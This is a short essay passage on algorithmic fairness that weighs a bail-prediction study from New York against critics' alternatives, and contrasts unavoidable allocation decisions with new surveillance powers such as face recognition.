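*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), by Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, compared New York City judges' bail decisions with decisions based on an algorithm's predictions of defendants' behaviour. In simulations, the algorithm could have jailed up to 41.9% fewer people with no increase in crime, while also reducing racial disparities. These results rely on estimates of how jailed defendants would have behaved if released, so results in a real court might differ. But gains of that size are a serious reason not to dismiss algorithms merely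 because they are imperfect.

Opponents of pretrial detention would compare the algorithm with a policy of releasing nearly everyone and helping them get to their hearings, which the New York simulations did not test. Amsterdam, too, could investigate fewer people, whether a model or a caseworker selects them. When researchers compare an algorithm only with the person who now makes the decision, they leave out the remedies that critics say debiasing diverts attention from.

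When a decision has to be made anyway, rejecting a corrected algorithm may leave it to a more biased person or program. For example, someone must still choose which patients get a dedicated nurse. Face recognition in a city's squares, however, would give the police a new power, since no staff could identify everyone who walks past. A city that rejects it doesn't have to find people to do the same work, so the bias of human officers is a poor argument for building it.
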